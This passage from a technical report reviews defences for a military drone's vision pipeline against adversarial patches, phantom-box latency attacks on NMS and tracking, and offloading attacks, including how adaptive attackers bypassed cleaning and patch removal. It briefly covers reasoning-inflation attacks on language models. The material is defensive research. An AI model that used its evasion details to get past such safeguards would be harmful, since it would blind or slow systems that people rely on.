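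Developers can also train models directly against patches. Winter and colleagues' review describes Meta Adversarial Training, which targets patches that work on many images, and a method that makes the detector rely less on an object's surroundings. The second method is a natural defense against patterned strips on the ground around a car. However, a truck seen from high up fills few pixels, so a detector that relies less on the road beside it may also find fewer trucks when there is no attack.

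### Training against phantom boxes

*Can't Slow Me Down* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes three changes to the usual adversarial training method to defend against latency attacks that flood NMS with boxes.

The method attacked only the objectness part of the loss, which penalises the detector for reporting an object in an empty place or missing a real one. Changing a picture through this part had nearly the same effect on the detector's output as a real latency attack, with a similarity of 0.875 to 0.95, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity was 0 to 0.2 for the part of the loss that covers object classes. The method also worked on YOLOv8, which has no separate objectness score.

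They also applied the attack only to the background, not to the real objects. Smaller pixel changes are enough to create phantom boxes in empty areas, so training there protects the weakest part of the picture and harms the detection of real objects less.

Finally, they used the hardware's speed to decide when to stop. They model the time NMS takes for *C* boxes as *aC*² + *bC*, where *a* depends on how fast the board compares boxes and *b* on how fast it moves data between its processors. If the deadline is *T* and the network itself takes *T*₀, the largest number of boxes that still meets the deadline is:

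*C* = (−*b* + √(*b*² + 4*a*(*T* − *T*₀)))/(2*a*)

The formula printed in the paper has a minus sign inside the root and omits the first −*b*, so the limit it gives would fall as the available time grew. The team doesn't need to know *a* and *b*, because its test with made-up boxes gives the limit for the drone's board. If attacked pictures still produce too many boxes, the developers shrink the spared areas around objects and train again.

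On a Jetson Orin NX, a faster relative of the small drone's module, the hardened detector ran at 43 frames per second under attack, while the ordinary one ran at 13.

The loss of accuracy is harder to accept. Wang and colleagues highlight a case in which YOLOv5s lost only 4.4 points on clean everyday photographs, but the same detector lost 16.1 points on driving pictures. These are their results for YOLOv8s, a larger version of the drone's detector:

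| Test pictures | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, hardened | *Overload* attack, ordinary training | *Overload* attack, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (VOC) | 82.5 | 72.6 | 7.7 | 66.5 |
| Everyday photographs (COCO) | 57.7 | 45.7 | 20.1 | 42.0 |
| Driving (BDD) | 53.4 | 39.3 | 5.7 | 36.0 |

The driving pictures, with their small vehicles and large areas of background, are closest to what the drone films. On these, the hardened detector lost 14.1 points on clean pictures and gained 30.3 on attacked ones, so hardening raises average accuracy only if the enemy attacks more than about 32 percent of the frames. This calculation ignores late frames, which were the reason for the training. But if the drone's board passes the test with all 8,400 boxes, the team would give up a quarter of the detector's clean score for little benefit.

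The training attacks changed each colour value by at most 1 step out of 255, so a much stronger pattern, such as one from a projector, may get past the defence. Wang and colleagues tested three existing digital attacks, and in their survey Gu and colleagues list this defence among those that nobody has tested against an adaptive latency attacker. The training also doesn't limit how much work the tracker does.

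Phantom objects are easier to create in scenes where they seem to belong. Wang and colleagues could add more false cars than false boats to a picture of a racetrack, but more false boats than false cars to a picture of a beach. If the team does use this training, it should concentrate on false vehicles on roads and tracks.

### Cutting the patch out of the picture

A patch-removal defence finds suspicious regions of an image and blanks or repaints them before the detector processes the image. Defences differ in how they identify these regions. LGS smooths areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. SAC uses a network trained to outline patches, while NutNet is trained on ordinary images and removes whatever doesn't resemble them. PAD needs no training and looks for regions that are unrelated to the scene and differ from their surroundings.

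Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared such methods on 94 types of patch and 11 detectors. The attacker knew each detector but had not designed the patches to beat the defences. The table gives the average precision for finding people, for a selection of the methods. The lowest score is the worst result for any detector:

| Defence | Average score | Lowest score | Time per picture |
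|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | – | – |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 | 44 ms |
| Adyolo | 63.1 | 26.6 | 62 ms |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 | 71 ms |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 | 459 ms |
| LGS | 71.6 | 29.6 | 832 ms |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 | 32,100 ms |

NutNet is the best choice here, since it has the highest average, the highest minimum and a fairly short running time. But even SAC takes longer than the 33 milliseconds the drone has for each frame. If the drone could spread NutNet's 71 milliseconds over the 3 milliseconds left in each frame, it could clean one frame in 24, or one every 0.8 seconds and 16 metres of flight. The drone's board may well be slower than the computer in the benchmark.

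An average can also hide a defence that works badly with a particular detector. NutNet, for example, slightly lowered YOLOv7's score on patched pictures, from 65.1 to 63.7. Locating a patch also does not guarantee that the detector will find the object. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but fewer attacks succeeded against NutNet. A team should therefore judge a defence by how many trucks it helps the detector recover.

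Patches that look like natural images are harder to remove. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the patches' pixel statistics, which closely follow those of ordinary pictures. They retrained existing defences on a wider range of patches, which improved them by an average of 15.09 points. They also printed 30 patches and photographed them with a phone from 3 to 9 metres away. The defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of straight on, which is the view a drone has when it looks straight down at a patch on a roof. Scores in that range were 30 to 50 percent lower than at other angles.

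Removing a roof patch from the image may not help much, because the roof underneath is still hidden. In Woo and Lee's tests, even a roof patch of random colours caused most of the loss in precision, and a blank rectangle could cause a similar loss. Patch removal is more promising where the patch covers a small part of the object or lies beside it.

When Zheng and colleagues redesigned the attacks with knowledge of the defences, the new patches bypassed them to a substantial degree. Defences that used complex or random models, or properties common to most patches, resisted the new patches better than the others. For the drone, this vulnerability makes patch removal more useful after landing than during flight. NutNet could clean an hour of video saved at one frame per second in a little over four minutes, whereas PAD would need 32 hours.

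### What a certificate proves

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a stated size can defeat it on certain images. The proof holds even if the attacker knows how the defence works.

Many of these methods use masks. The software makes copies of the picture, each with a blank square in a different place. It spaces the squares so that at least one of them completely covers any patch of the stated size. The proof for detecting an attack then has three steps:

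1. Suppose a classifier labels a clean picture, and every masked copy of it, as "truck".
2. An enemy adds a patch. In one masked copy, the square covers the patch, so that copy is identical to a masked copy of the clean picture and the classifier still labels it "truck".
3. If the patch makes the classifier label the full picture "bus", the full picture and that copy get different labels, and the software raises an alarm.

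This argument fails if the classifier was already wrong about the clean picture or gave some of its masked copies different labels. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) address both cases in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* with HiCert, a method that can certify pictures that earlier methods could not. They also report that it stopped a significantly higher share of actual patch attacks than competing methods.

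Processing the masked copies takes a lot of computing. For patches up to *p* pixels wide and squares spaced *s* pixels apart, each square must be at least *p* + *s* − 1 pixels wide. For a picture 640 pixels wide, with patches up to 64 pixels wide and a spacing of 97 pixels, the squares are 160 pixels wide and there are six positions in each direction, or 36 copies. At 25 milliseconds per copy, checking one picture takes 0.9 seconds, during which the camera records 27 frames. Larger squares would reduce the number of copies, but they would also hide more real objects, so the method could certify fewer pictures.

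Object detectors need a different proof because a picture can contain many objects. Winter and colleagues' review describes two methods. DetectorGuard scans the picture with a separately hardened classifier to find objects the detector missed, so its guarantee applies to patches that hide objects. ObjectSeeker masks parts of the picture to neutralise a patch without knowing where it is or what it looks like.

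The guarantee depends on the drone's height because the patch size is stated in pixels. With a 60-degree camera and a picture 640 pixels wide, a roof patch 1.2 metres wide stays under 64 pixels only while the drone is more than about 10 metres above it. Zheng and colleagues point out that certified defences also assume a fixed number of patches, so a certificate for one patch doesn't cover three strips on the ground around a car. It also doesn't cover a dummy truck, a mirror in front of a lidar or a pattern projected over the whole scene, and it doesn't limit how long the detector takes.

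The published percentage of certified pictures comes from a test set with known labels. If a method certifies 60 percent of the pictures, the other 40 percent have no guarantee. In flight, the drone has no label and no clean version of a picture that may already contain a patch, so it can't simply check whether the proof applies. *MRCert* (2026) attempts to certify such pictures after deployment.

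Certified detection also raises an alarm without supplying the right answer. Gu and colleagues warn in their survey that an enemy can trigger alarms on purpose until the system stops giving answers. The drone would then lose the use of its detector even though the proof was correct.

### Compressing and purifying the picture

Other defences alter the whole image to destroy an attack's pattern without locating it. JPEG compression discards fine detail. Diffusion purification adds noise, then uses a generative model to rebuild a plausible clean image.

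*Latency NMS Attacks*, the study behind EVADE, reports that all three defences it tested worked against attacks on NMS. The survey by Gu and colleagues gives figures for two defences that clean the picture. On YOLOv8n, the small drone's detector, the four attacks left 152 to 300 boxes after NMS. PDM-Pure, a diffusion purifier, reduced this to 5 in every case, the same as for clean pictures, and left 4 or 5 on two other YOLO models. JPEG compression did nearly as well on YOLOv8n, except against *Overload*, which still left 55 boxes. On YOLOv12n, the Daedalus attack left 64 boxes after JPEG compression.

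The software kept at most 300 boxes after NMS, so thousands could have entered NMS even when the final count was 300. Purification probably reduced the number entering NMS too, because it acts before the detector, but the purifier itself takes time. DIFFender, another defence that uses a diffusion model, took 12.2 seconds per picture in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark. A drone that took 12 seconds to clean each picture would save only a few milliseconds in NMS, so the defence would delay it far more than the attack would.

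Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *GateDrain*, tested input cleaning against an attack that lowers a small onboard model's confidence in its answer, so that the device sends the picture to a larger model in the cloud. The twelve settings they tested included three levels of JPEG compression, coarser colours, added noise, a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, and random resizing. None needed training. Without an attack, the device sent 46.3 percent of 1,000 pictures to the cloud, and the attack raised this to 99.9 percent.

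When the attacker ignored the cleaning, the strongest JPEG setting gave the best of the twelve results, reducing the share of attacked pictures sent to the cloud to 85.6 percent. Gu and colleagues then took the cleaning into account when calculating the attack. For random steps, they averaged over several possible outcomes. An attacker can't calculate which way to change each pixel through steps such as JPEG, so they cleaned the picture normally but calculated the changes as if cleaning had no effect. With every setting, at least 99.8 percent of attacked pictures then went to the cloud. The strongest settings also lowered accuracy on unattacked pictures by up to 6.1 percentage points and raised the share of them sent to the cloud by up to 7.5 points.

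EVADE's success is consistent with these failures because the attackers in its tests did not adapt to the cleaning. Cleaning weakened such attacks in both studies. Only *GateDrain* also tested attackers who knew about the cleaning, and against them the benefit disappeared.

The cleaning was also much weaker in *GateDrain* before the attacker adapted, probably because the two attacks need opposite confidence scores. Phantom boxes need high scores, which blurring or compressing a picture tends to lower. The attack on the onboard model needs low scores, so the damage from cleaning tends to help it.

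*GateDrain* shows that a good result against an unprepared attacker is weak evidence for a defence. It did not test diffusion purification or an object detector, so it doesn't prove that PDM-Pure would fail on the drone. Neither study sent its attacks through a camera. Compression may also do little against a printed patch, because attackers already favour broad, smooth areas of colour that JPEG largely preserves.

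Cleaning designed for one attack can be more practical. The survey by Gu and colleagues describes DefQ, which removes the frequencies that DeepSloth adds to make a multi-exit network run all its layers. DefQ restored early exits to at least 85 percent and can run inside a camera's existing JPEG step. Its designers expected this kind of cleaning to survive adaptive attacks, but the *GateDrain* results make that doubtful. Another method, adaptive resizing, cut NMS time on an attacked YOLOv5-large by 90 percent.

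### Carrying different models

If an attack on one detector fails on another, a drone that carries both may still detect a truck that the first one misses. The benefit depends on the attack. In Winter and colleagues' tests, a mislabelling attack built on YOLOv3 cut that detector's score by 74.5 percent but YOLOX's by only 12.1 percent. The feature-distorting attack did nearly as much damage to YOLOX as to YOLOv3, so adding YOLOX would have helped very little. In the EVADE tests, latency attacks on NMS transferred poorly to other detectors.

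The software also needs a rule for combining the detectors' answers. If the drone reports a truck when either detector finds one, a patch has to fool both to hide a truck, but a pattern can create a false one by fooling only one. Requiring both detectors to agree makes false trucks harder to create but real ones easier to hide. With a majority vote among three, an attacker would have to fool two detectors to do either, but at 25 milliseconds each, three detectors need 75 milliseconds per frame.

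Even two detectors need 50 milliseconds, which exceeds the drone's budget. The drone could instead alternate them, using one for odd frames and the other for even ones. A patch that fools only one detector would then hide the truck in every other frame, and a tracker that keeps unmatched tracks for a second should bridge the gaps. Alternating two detectors of similar size would use about as much power as running one. The second set of weights would take up some of the board's 8 GB of memory, although Chen and colleagues' pair of models needed only 350 MB. The main drawbacks are that real trucks would take longer to confirm and that training and testing would double.

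A more powerful board could run both on every frame. If it drew 5 watts more, a drone that already uses 225 watts would lose about 40 seconds of a 30-minute flight, before counting the board's extra weight.

Putting different models on different drones takes no extra time, memory or power in flight. An enemy who captures one drone then gets the weights for only part of the fleet, and a second pass by a drone with the other model may find a truck that the first one missed. An enemy who captures both kinds of drone can compute one pattern designed to fool both models, as Shapira and colleagues did with three versions of YOLO. Using different models also doesn't help much against a good decoy.

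Using a detector without NMS as the second model would not remove the latency threat, because the attack in Gu and colleagues' *TrackFlood* slows the tracker instead.

### A selection for the small drone

The small drone can afford very little extra work per frame, its clean accuracy matters on every flight, and the enemy may have its weights. The team should therefore begin with methods that add nothing to the frame time, and keep the slow ones for saved video:

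| Method | Main protection | Cost on this drone | Adaptive attack tried? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on its own clean overhead pictures | Mild deceptive changes | None in flight | No | Always |
| Training on a mixture of strong attacks | Digital deception; patches only if the team adds them | About 3 points of accuracy in tests on YOLOv3 | No | Yes, with printed patches added, if the loss on its own pictures is similar |
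| Training against phantom boxes | Overloaded NMS | About 14 points on driving pictures with YOLOv8s | No | Only if 8,400 boxes make a frame late and a limit on boxes can't solve it |
| Patch removal | Patches on or beside a vehicle | At least 44 ms per picture | Yes, with substantial success | On saved video after landing |
| Certified masking | One patch up to a set size in pixels | About 0.9 s per picture in the example | The proof covers it, within its limits | On selected saved pictures |
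| JPEG compression | Fine digital patterns | Some accuracy; delay to be timed on the board | Yes, and it failed | Not as a security measure |
| Diffusion purification | Phantom boxes from digital attacks | Probably seconds per picture | No | No |
| Different models on different drones | Attacks that don't transfer; capture of one drone | Twice the training and testing | Yes, for phantom boxes: one pattern worked on three models | Yes, if the team can maintain two models |
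| Two models on alternate frames | Patches that fool only one model | More memory, slower confirmation | As above | Try it if field tests show that patches transfer poorly |

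## Limiting the work the device will accept

Training and cleaning are meant to keep phantom objects out of the detector's output. A limit on work restricts how much computing the phantoms that still get through can cause. If the tracker compares at most 600 pairs of tracks and detections per frame, a pattern that creates a thousand phantoms can't push it past that limit.

The limit applies whether or not the picture is hostile. A monitor has to detect hostile pictures, and an attacker can keep redesigning the input until the monitor gets it wrong. The survey by Gu and colleagues reports an extreme case from language models, in which an attack called ReasoningBomb, which makes a model reason at great length, got past three kinds of detector between 98.4 and 99.8 percent of the time. The limit has no such error rate because it counts real and false objects alike.

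A cap on the device's workload also affects ordinary scenes that exceed it. A drone that tracks at most 20 vehicles will leave at least 40 untracked in a vehicle park of 60, whether or not an enemy is trying to slow it down.

### Before or after the expensive step

An admission cap limits the work of the stage it guards, while an emission cap usually helps only the stages that follow.

*Latency NMS Attacks*, the study behind EVADE, carried out the best-known test of a cap on a detector by lowering the maximum number of detections per picture from 300 to 10. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, this reduced the number of boxes reported under four attacks from 152–300 to 6–8. Clean pictures gave 5 boxes with the same cap. These results don't show that the cap reduced the work NMS did, because the software applied it after NMS had finished, so the count could not have exceeded 10 however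 long NMS had taken.

The code that Ultralytics publishes for its YOLO detectors has both kinds of cap. It processes each picture in this order:

1. It discards boxes that score below the confidence threshold, which is 0.25 by default.
2. If more than 30,000 boxes remain, it keeps the 30,000 with the highest scores.
3. It runs NMS.
4. It keeps at most 300 of the surviving boxes.

Step 2 caps the number of boxes that enter NMS, but the default cap has no effect on the small drone because YOLOv8 never produces more than 8,400 boxes when each box has one label. A team that wants to limit the work NMS does has to lower this cap. Lowering the number in step 4 does not make NMS any faster.

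Other software has a stricter cap. NVIDIA's *NMS*, a documentation page for its TensorRT software, describes a version of NMS that considers at most 5,000 boxes per picture, or 2,000 on some older chips. A developer can lower the limit but not raise it. On the drone, a limit of 5,000 boxes would reduce the worst case from about 35.3 million comparisons to 12.5 million. In an older NVIDIA component, the topK setting limits the boxes that enter NMS and keepTopK limits those kept afterwards, so a hurried developer could easily change the wrong one.

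An emission cap can limit the work NMS does if the software stops as soon as it has enough boxes. NMS processes boxes from the highest score down, so a version that stopped after keeping 10 boxes would need at most 10 × 8,400 = 84,000 comparisons. According to the survey, however, the usual software finds all the surviving boxes before discarding the excess.

The cap in step 4 is still useful because it limits what enters the tracker. With 300 detections per frame and tracks that last 30 frames, the tracker could hold about 9,000 tracks and make 2.7 million comparisons per frame. A cap of 60 detections per frame reduces those figures to 1,800 tracks and 108,000 comparisons.

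### Three limits inside the tracker

Even with a cap on detections, the track pool can still grow from frame to frame, and SlowTrack uses this growth to overload it. TrackShield, a defence by Gu and colleagues that monitors the number of tracks, therefore sets its limits inside the tracker and responds in three ways.

When the monitor flags a single frame, the tracker can start at most 15 new tracks in it, beginning with the highest-confidence detections. This limit doesn't affect existing tracks, but it may delay tracking of a real vehicle until a later frame.

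When the monitor flags three of the last five frames, the tracker also prunes doubtful tracks. It deletes any track that meets at least two of three conditions: the track is less than 3 frames old, it has had fewer than 2 matches since it started or resumed, or its confidence is below 0.3. Every new track meets the first two conditions in its first frame, so while pruning is active, the tracker deletes every new track, however clear the object. In one test, pruning was active in 341 of 400 frames and deleted all 1,361 tracks that began in those frames.

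**Capping each matching stage.** This response is always on and doesn't depend on the monitor. ByteTrack, the tracker in the main tests, matches in three stages. It matches tracks to confident detections, then matches some of the leftover tracks to less confident detections, and finally deals with tracks too new to be confirmed. A cap on the first stage alone would let an attacker flood the second with low-scoring boxes, so TrackShield limits both tracks and detections in all three:

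| Stage | Most tracks | Most detections | Most pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident detections | 24 | 20 | 480 |
| Less confident detections | 4 | 19 | 76 |
| Unconfirmed tracks | 2 | 4 | 8 |

With the caps, the total is 564 track-detection pairs per frame. Without them, 1,678 tracks and 500 detections could produce about 839,000. The tracker prioritizes the most confident detections and the tracks with the longest run of matches. It discards the other detections for that frame but keeps the other tracks for later.

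Gu and colleagues tested the three responses on a Jetson AGX Orin, separately and together:

| Test | Average tracks | Average tracking time | Whole-frame time that 99% of frames stay within | Frames over 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no limits | 20.5 | 3.27 ms | 41.4 ms | 0% |
| No attack, all limits | 20.5 | 4.35 ms | 42.4 ms | 0% |
| Attack, no limits | 1,677.7 | 139.90 ms | 190.9 ms | 100% |
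| Attack, capped new tracks and pruning | 365.0 | 44.18 ms | 94.6 ms | 100% |
| Attack, capped matching only | 489.7 | 12.62 ms | 58.4 ms | 79.6% |
| Attack, all limits | 1.8 | 6.27 ms | 48.8 ms | 0.7% |

The complete defence cut tracking time under attack from 139.90 to 6.27 milliseconds, and the 99th-percentile time for the whole frame from 190.9 to 48.8 milliseconds. On the six videos where the attack worked, tracking under attack was 22.9 to 26.9 times faster with the defence than without it.

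The matching caps achieved most of this. With the matching caps on, the cap on new tracks had no effect, because at most four detections reached the point where a new track could start, and its limit was 15. Pruning still helped because it removed tracks that the matching caps had only set aside.

The average for capped matching alone would have been higher under a longer attack. In the version of ByteTrack tested, a track never expires if the cap excludes it while it is still active, so the pool of tracks grew steadily throughout the 300 measured frames. A team that uses these caps should make sure that excluded tracks expire like any others.

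Timing would also be tight on the small drone. With every limit on, the attack still slowed tracking by 3 milliseconds, which is all the slack the drone has, and the drone's board is slower than the one in the test. Gu and colleagues counted a frame as late only if it took more than 50 milliseconds, because their detector already missed a 33-millisecond deadline without an attack.

### On time and nearly blind

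TrackShield keeps the tracker fast under attack but doesn't restore its accuracy. The standard accuracy score is:

score = 100 × (1 − (missed objects + false objects + identity switches) / real objects)

An identity switch occurs when the tracker confuses one object with another. The score falls below zero if the errors outnumber the real objects. Gu and colleagues measured it on 400 frames in which people had marked 12,075 real objects, counting an object once for every frame it appears in:

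| Test | Missed | False | Identity switches | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no limits | 3,860 | 1,175 | 89 | 57.57 |
| No attack, all limits | 4,007 | 1,162 | 83 | 56.51 |
| Attack, no limits | 8,263 | 189,508 | 752 | −1,544.08 |
| Attack, all limits | 12,047 | 36 | 0 | −0.07 |

These figures come from the TrackShield paper and replace the survey's, which put the score under attack at 1.08. When there was no attack, the defence lowered the score by about one point. Under attack, it removed nearly all the false objects, but the tracker found only 28 of the 12,075 real ones. Without the defence, the tracker found 3,812 real objects, mixed with 189,508 false reports.

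Sparing new tracks and relaxing the pruning rule did not solve the problem. The number of false objects rose to 6,021, and the tracker still missed more than 95 percent of the real ones. The false objects probably outranked the real ones for the few places the caps left.

Gu and colleagues argue that a prompt but poor answer is better than a late one because the rest of the system has a chance to respond, but this holds only if the rest of the system is told that the answer is poor. When a capped tracker reports almost nothing, its output looks the same as it would over an empty field, so the drone should mark its map as unreliable when the caps keep taking effect. A single capped frame is not enough reason to do so, since the caps also took effect in 11.2 percent of frames without an attack.

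The defence can also do harm when the attack hardly works. On the one video where the attack failed, the defence still cut the average pool to 4 tracks, about a tenth of its normal size. An enemy might create just enough phantoms to keep pruning active, so that the tracker never starts a track for a real truck.

Nobody has tested TrackShield against attacks designed to beat it, because Gu and colleagues used attacks designed for the undefended tracker. An attacker who knows the caps still can't make the matching step process more than 564 pairs, but can try to overload a step that has no cap.

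Re-identification is one such step. Some trackers run a small network on every detection to describe its appearance, which helps them recognise an object that reappears. In a test with one of these trackers, TrackShield reduced tracking time under attack from 26.65 to 10.94 seconds per frame. Re-identification took about 10.85 seconds of the remaining time because it processed every detection before the caps applied.

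### A cap between the detector and the tracker

A cap placed before the tracker limits re-identification too. In *TrackFlood*, Gu and colleagues tested this kind of cap against their own attack on detectors without NMS. They used the weaker of their two main patterns and ByteTrack. "Detections kept" is the share of detections on unattacked video that the cap let through:

| Detector | Cap per frame | Detections kept | Time under attack, as a multiple of normal |
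|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-l | None | 100% | 1.08 |
| RT-DETR-l | 20 | 70% | 1.06 |
| RT-DETR-l | 10 | 42% | 1.01 |
| RT-DETR-l | 3 per region | 33% | 1.04 |
| YOLO26-n | None | 100% | 1.17 |
| YOLO26-n | 10 | 95% | 1.10 |
| YOLO26-n | 5 | 67% | 1.03 |
| YOLO26-n | 3 per region | 88% | 1.09 |

On RT-DETR, a cap of 10 removed nearly all the delay but admitted only 42 percent of the normal detections. The cap does more harm than good here, since the attack without it slowed the frame by 8 percent and made no frame late in the tests. The cap might be worthwhile against the stronger pattern, which made 26 percent of frames late with the same detector and tracker, but that combination was not tested.

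The regional cap divides the picture into a grid and accepts up to three detections from each region. It is meant to stop phantoms that spread across the picture, but on RT-DETR it kept fewer normal detections than the cap of 10 and was slower under attack. This is probably because real vehicles cluster in a few regions and soon reach the limit, while scattered phantoms can take three places in every region. The cap would work especially poorly for a drone looking for columns of trucks.

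These caps still let the pool grow over time, to about 300 tracks with a cap of 10. An attacker who knows the limit may also give phantoms higher scores than real vehicles, so the phantoms take all ten places.

A simpler filter, based on object class, would have removed part of this attack. Many of the phantoms were chairs, umbrellas and other objects that don't matter to a car, but the pipeline still passed them to the tracker. The drone should discard every class it isn't looking for before tracking, although an attacker can respond by creating phantoms of a class it is looking for, such as trucks.

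### Limits on time

A time limit covers delays that a count does not, such as those caused by heat or another program. It works only if the software checks the clock early enough to stop.

The NMS code from Ultralytics has a time limit of 2 seconds plus 0.05 seconds per picture, but checks it only after finishing each picture. If a batch of pictures exceeds the limit, the code skips any that remain. This doesn't help a drone that processes one picture at a time, because the code finishes the picture before logging a warning that it took too long. The limit for a single picture, 2.05 seconds, is also 62 times as long as the drone has for a frame.

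A useful limit for the drone would interrupt NMS after a few milliseconds and return the boxes kept so far, which are the highest-scoring ones. If matching runs out of time, the tracker could use its predicted positions for that frame. Skipping a few frames does little harm, but if matching runs out of time on every frame, the predictions steadily worsen and the tracks eventually expire, so the attack causes missing data instead of delay.

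### Limits on energy

An energy budget matters most for an unattended sensor. Suppose a sensor has a 50 watt-hour battery that must last 180 days, which allows it 1,000 joules a day. Taking one reading a minute at 0.5 joules each uses 720 joules a day and leaves 280 in reserve.

If an attack doubled the energy per reading, the sensor would use 1,440 joules a day and its battery would last only 125 days. A daily budget of 1,000 joules would make the battery last longer, but the sensor would run out after less than 17 hours and stay off until the next day. An enemy could drain the budget in the daytime and drive past at night. An hourly budget of 41 joules is safer because the sensor can spread 41 readings over the hour, one every 88 seconds, which leaves the enemy no long gap to exploit.

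The small drone's board already has a limit of this kind in its power settings. A lower setting caps the power but slows every calculation, so frames could be late even without an attack.

There is little evidence on energy defences. Pruning, which removes weights from a network, is the only defence with direct energy measurements in the defence table of Gu and colleagues' survey. It reduced the energy overhead caused by poisoned training data from about 4 times to about 1.3 times, with some loss of accuracy. Pruning lowers energy use without setting a maximum, so it doesn't replace a budget.

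### Limits on output length

For a language model on a larger vehicle, a limit on output tokens also limits the computing needed to generate them, because the model does one step of computing for each token. The software that runs the model has to enforce this limit. Asking the model for short answers is weaker protection, since the model may ignore the request and an attacker may be able to alter it, but it can still save time. The survey by Gu and colleagues describes one such method that shortened reasoning on school mathematics problems from 741 to 225 tokens with almost no loss of accuracy, though the method doesn't guarantee a maximum length under attack.

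The team has to limit the length of the input as well as the output, because the model also takes time to read. Suppose a vehicle needs an answer within 10 seconds, and its model reads 200 tokens per second and writes 10. A captured document of 1,000 tokens takes 5 seconds to read, which leaves time for 50 tokens of output. A document of 2,000 tokens takes all 10 seconds to read, which leaves no time for an answer.

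A limit on reasoning is harder to choose than a limit on vehicles, because nobody knows in advance how much reasoning the next legitimate question will need. A limit that stops a planted puzzle may also stop the model halfway through a difficult order. Cutting off the output can reverse its meaning if the missing words contain an exception. A safer design has the model fill in a few short fields, such as vehicle type and position, and treats an incomplete form as no answer.

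### Setting a cap for the small drone

TrackShield sets its caps from normal video. For each matching stage, Gu and colleagues count the tracks and detections in every frame, take the 99th percentile of each count, add a 1 percent margin in the timing tests, and round up.

Suppose the team records an hour of ordinary flights, or 108,000 frames. To keep the example simple, treat matching as one stage. If 99 percent of the frames have at most 24 tracks and 18 detections, then:

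cap on tracks = 24 × 1.01 = 24.24, rounded up to 25

cap on detections = 18 × 1.01 = 18.18, rounded up to 19

The tracker then makes at most 25 × 19 = 475 comparisons per frame. The team needs both caps because limiting only the product to 475 would also allow 5 tracks and 95 detections.

By definition, up to 1 percent of normal frames exceed the 99th percentile, which is up to 1,080 frames, or 36 seconds of video, in the hour. Losing these frames matters mainly because crowded frames occur together, so the 36 seconds could be one pass over a vehicle park, which may be the most valuable part of the flight.

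The next table shows how many vehicles the tracker would leave out with this cap and with a looser one:

| Scene | Vehicles detected | Left out with a cap of 19 | Left out with a cap of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country road | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Column of trucks | 25 | 6 | 0 |
| Vehicle park | 60 | 41 | 0 |
| Large depot | 90 | 71 | 30 |

The tracker ranks detections by confidence, so it would tend to leave out the same vehicles in every frame, likely the small, shaded or partly camouflaged ones.

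TrackShield's published results probably understate this loss. Gu and colleagues set the caps for each video from clean frames of that video, but a drone has to use caps from earlier flights over other places. The average number of tracks in their seven videos ranged from 9.6 to 41.5. The cap of 24 tracks set from one video would exclude about two in five tracks in the busiest video.

It therefore seems better to set the cap as high as the board can handle. The team can already find that number by feeding the tracker made-up detections until a frame misses its deadline. If the board can handle 60 tracks and 60 detections, a cap of 60 protects the deadline as well as a cap of 19 does and drops nothing over the vehicle park. The 99th percentile then serves as a check. If the board can't handle even 25 tracks and 19 detections, the drone is too slow for its ordinary work, and the team needs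 a smaller detector or a lower frame rate.

The cap on the number of boxes sent to NMS is easier to choose. If each of 60 vehicles produces 10 candidate boxes, NMS receives 600, so a cap of 1,000 would discard none of them and would limit the worst case to about half a million comparisons. In their survey, Gu and colleagues found no published measurement of NMS time under attack with such a cap, so the team should measure it on the board.

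The drone can also save the count and bounding boxes of the vehicles it doesn't track, because the detector has already found them. A note that the drone saw 90 vehicles and tracked 60 is much more useful to a commander than a map showing only the 60.

### Why separate limits don't protect the whole system

A frame can be late even when every stage stays within its limit. Suppose NMS adds 1 millisecond to the normal time when it runs at its cap, the tracker adds 2.5 at its cap, and converting detections to map positions adds 1 at its cap. Each delay alone fits within the drone's 3 milliseconds of slack, but together they add 4.5, so the frame takes 34.5 milliseconds. The team has to test all the stages at their caps at the same time, or divide the 3 milliseconds among them.

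Dividing the slack in advance wastes some of it when only one stage is busy. The software could instead track the total time left in each frame. If NMS has used 2 of the spare milliseconds, the tracker might admit 30 detections in that frame and return to 60 in the next. This adds complexity, and the attacker could overload one stage to leave too little time for another.

Limiting the size of each operation does not protect the device if an attacker can increase the number of operations. Suppose a ground vehicle asks its language model to describe each new object in at most 60 tokens, which take 6 seconds to generate. Twenty phantom objects could keep the model busy for two minutes, so the vehicle also needs a limit on descriptions per minute.

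A hot chip takes longer to do the same number of comparisons, so a limit on operations does not guarantee a limit on time. Frames at maximum load heat the chip more than normal flight does, and caps that the team chose on a cool board may therefore be too high.

The survey by Gu and colleagues found no defence whose tests sent an attack through at least two kinds of stage and measured both the computing used and the final outcome, such as a collision or a completed mission. TrackShield comes closest because its tests timed the processing of the whole frame, but its guarantee covers only the matching step.

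## Operating and recovering without a central model

A capped device keeps running, but the answers it produces in time may be poor. If it has a link, it can send difficult pictures to a larger model. Without a link, it has to rely on what it has on board, and its crew may have to repair or replace the model without help from headquarters.

### Sending hard pictures to a larger model

The *GateDrain* attack, which input cleaning failed to stop, makes a device send away pictures it would otherwise handle itself. Gu and colleagues tested it on a system in which the device keeps its own answer only if the probabilities of the onboard model's two best guesses differ by more than 0.72. If the model gives "truck" 0.90 and "bus" 0.05, the difference is 0.85 and the device keeps its answer. If an altered picture changes the probabilities to 0.80 and 0.15, the difference falls to 0.65 and the device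 sends the picture away, even though its best guess is still "truck".

The onboard model took 1.3 milliseconds per picture on a Jetson Orin Nano Super, and the larger one took 27.4 on a data-centre chip. The attack's success depended on what the attacker had:

| What the attacker had | Normally sent away | Sent away under attack |
|---|---|---|
| The complete onboard model | 46.3% | 99.9% |
| A similar model | 46.3% | 69.4% |
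| Only the knowledge of whether the device sent each picture, with up to 31 observations | 46.3% | 88.5% |
| One fixed pattern for every picture | 45.9% | 78.8% |

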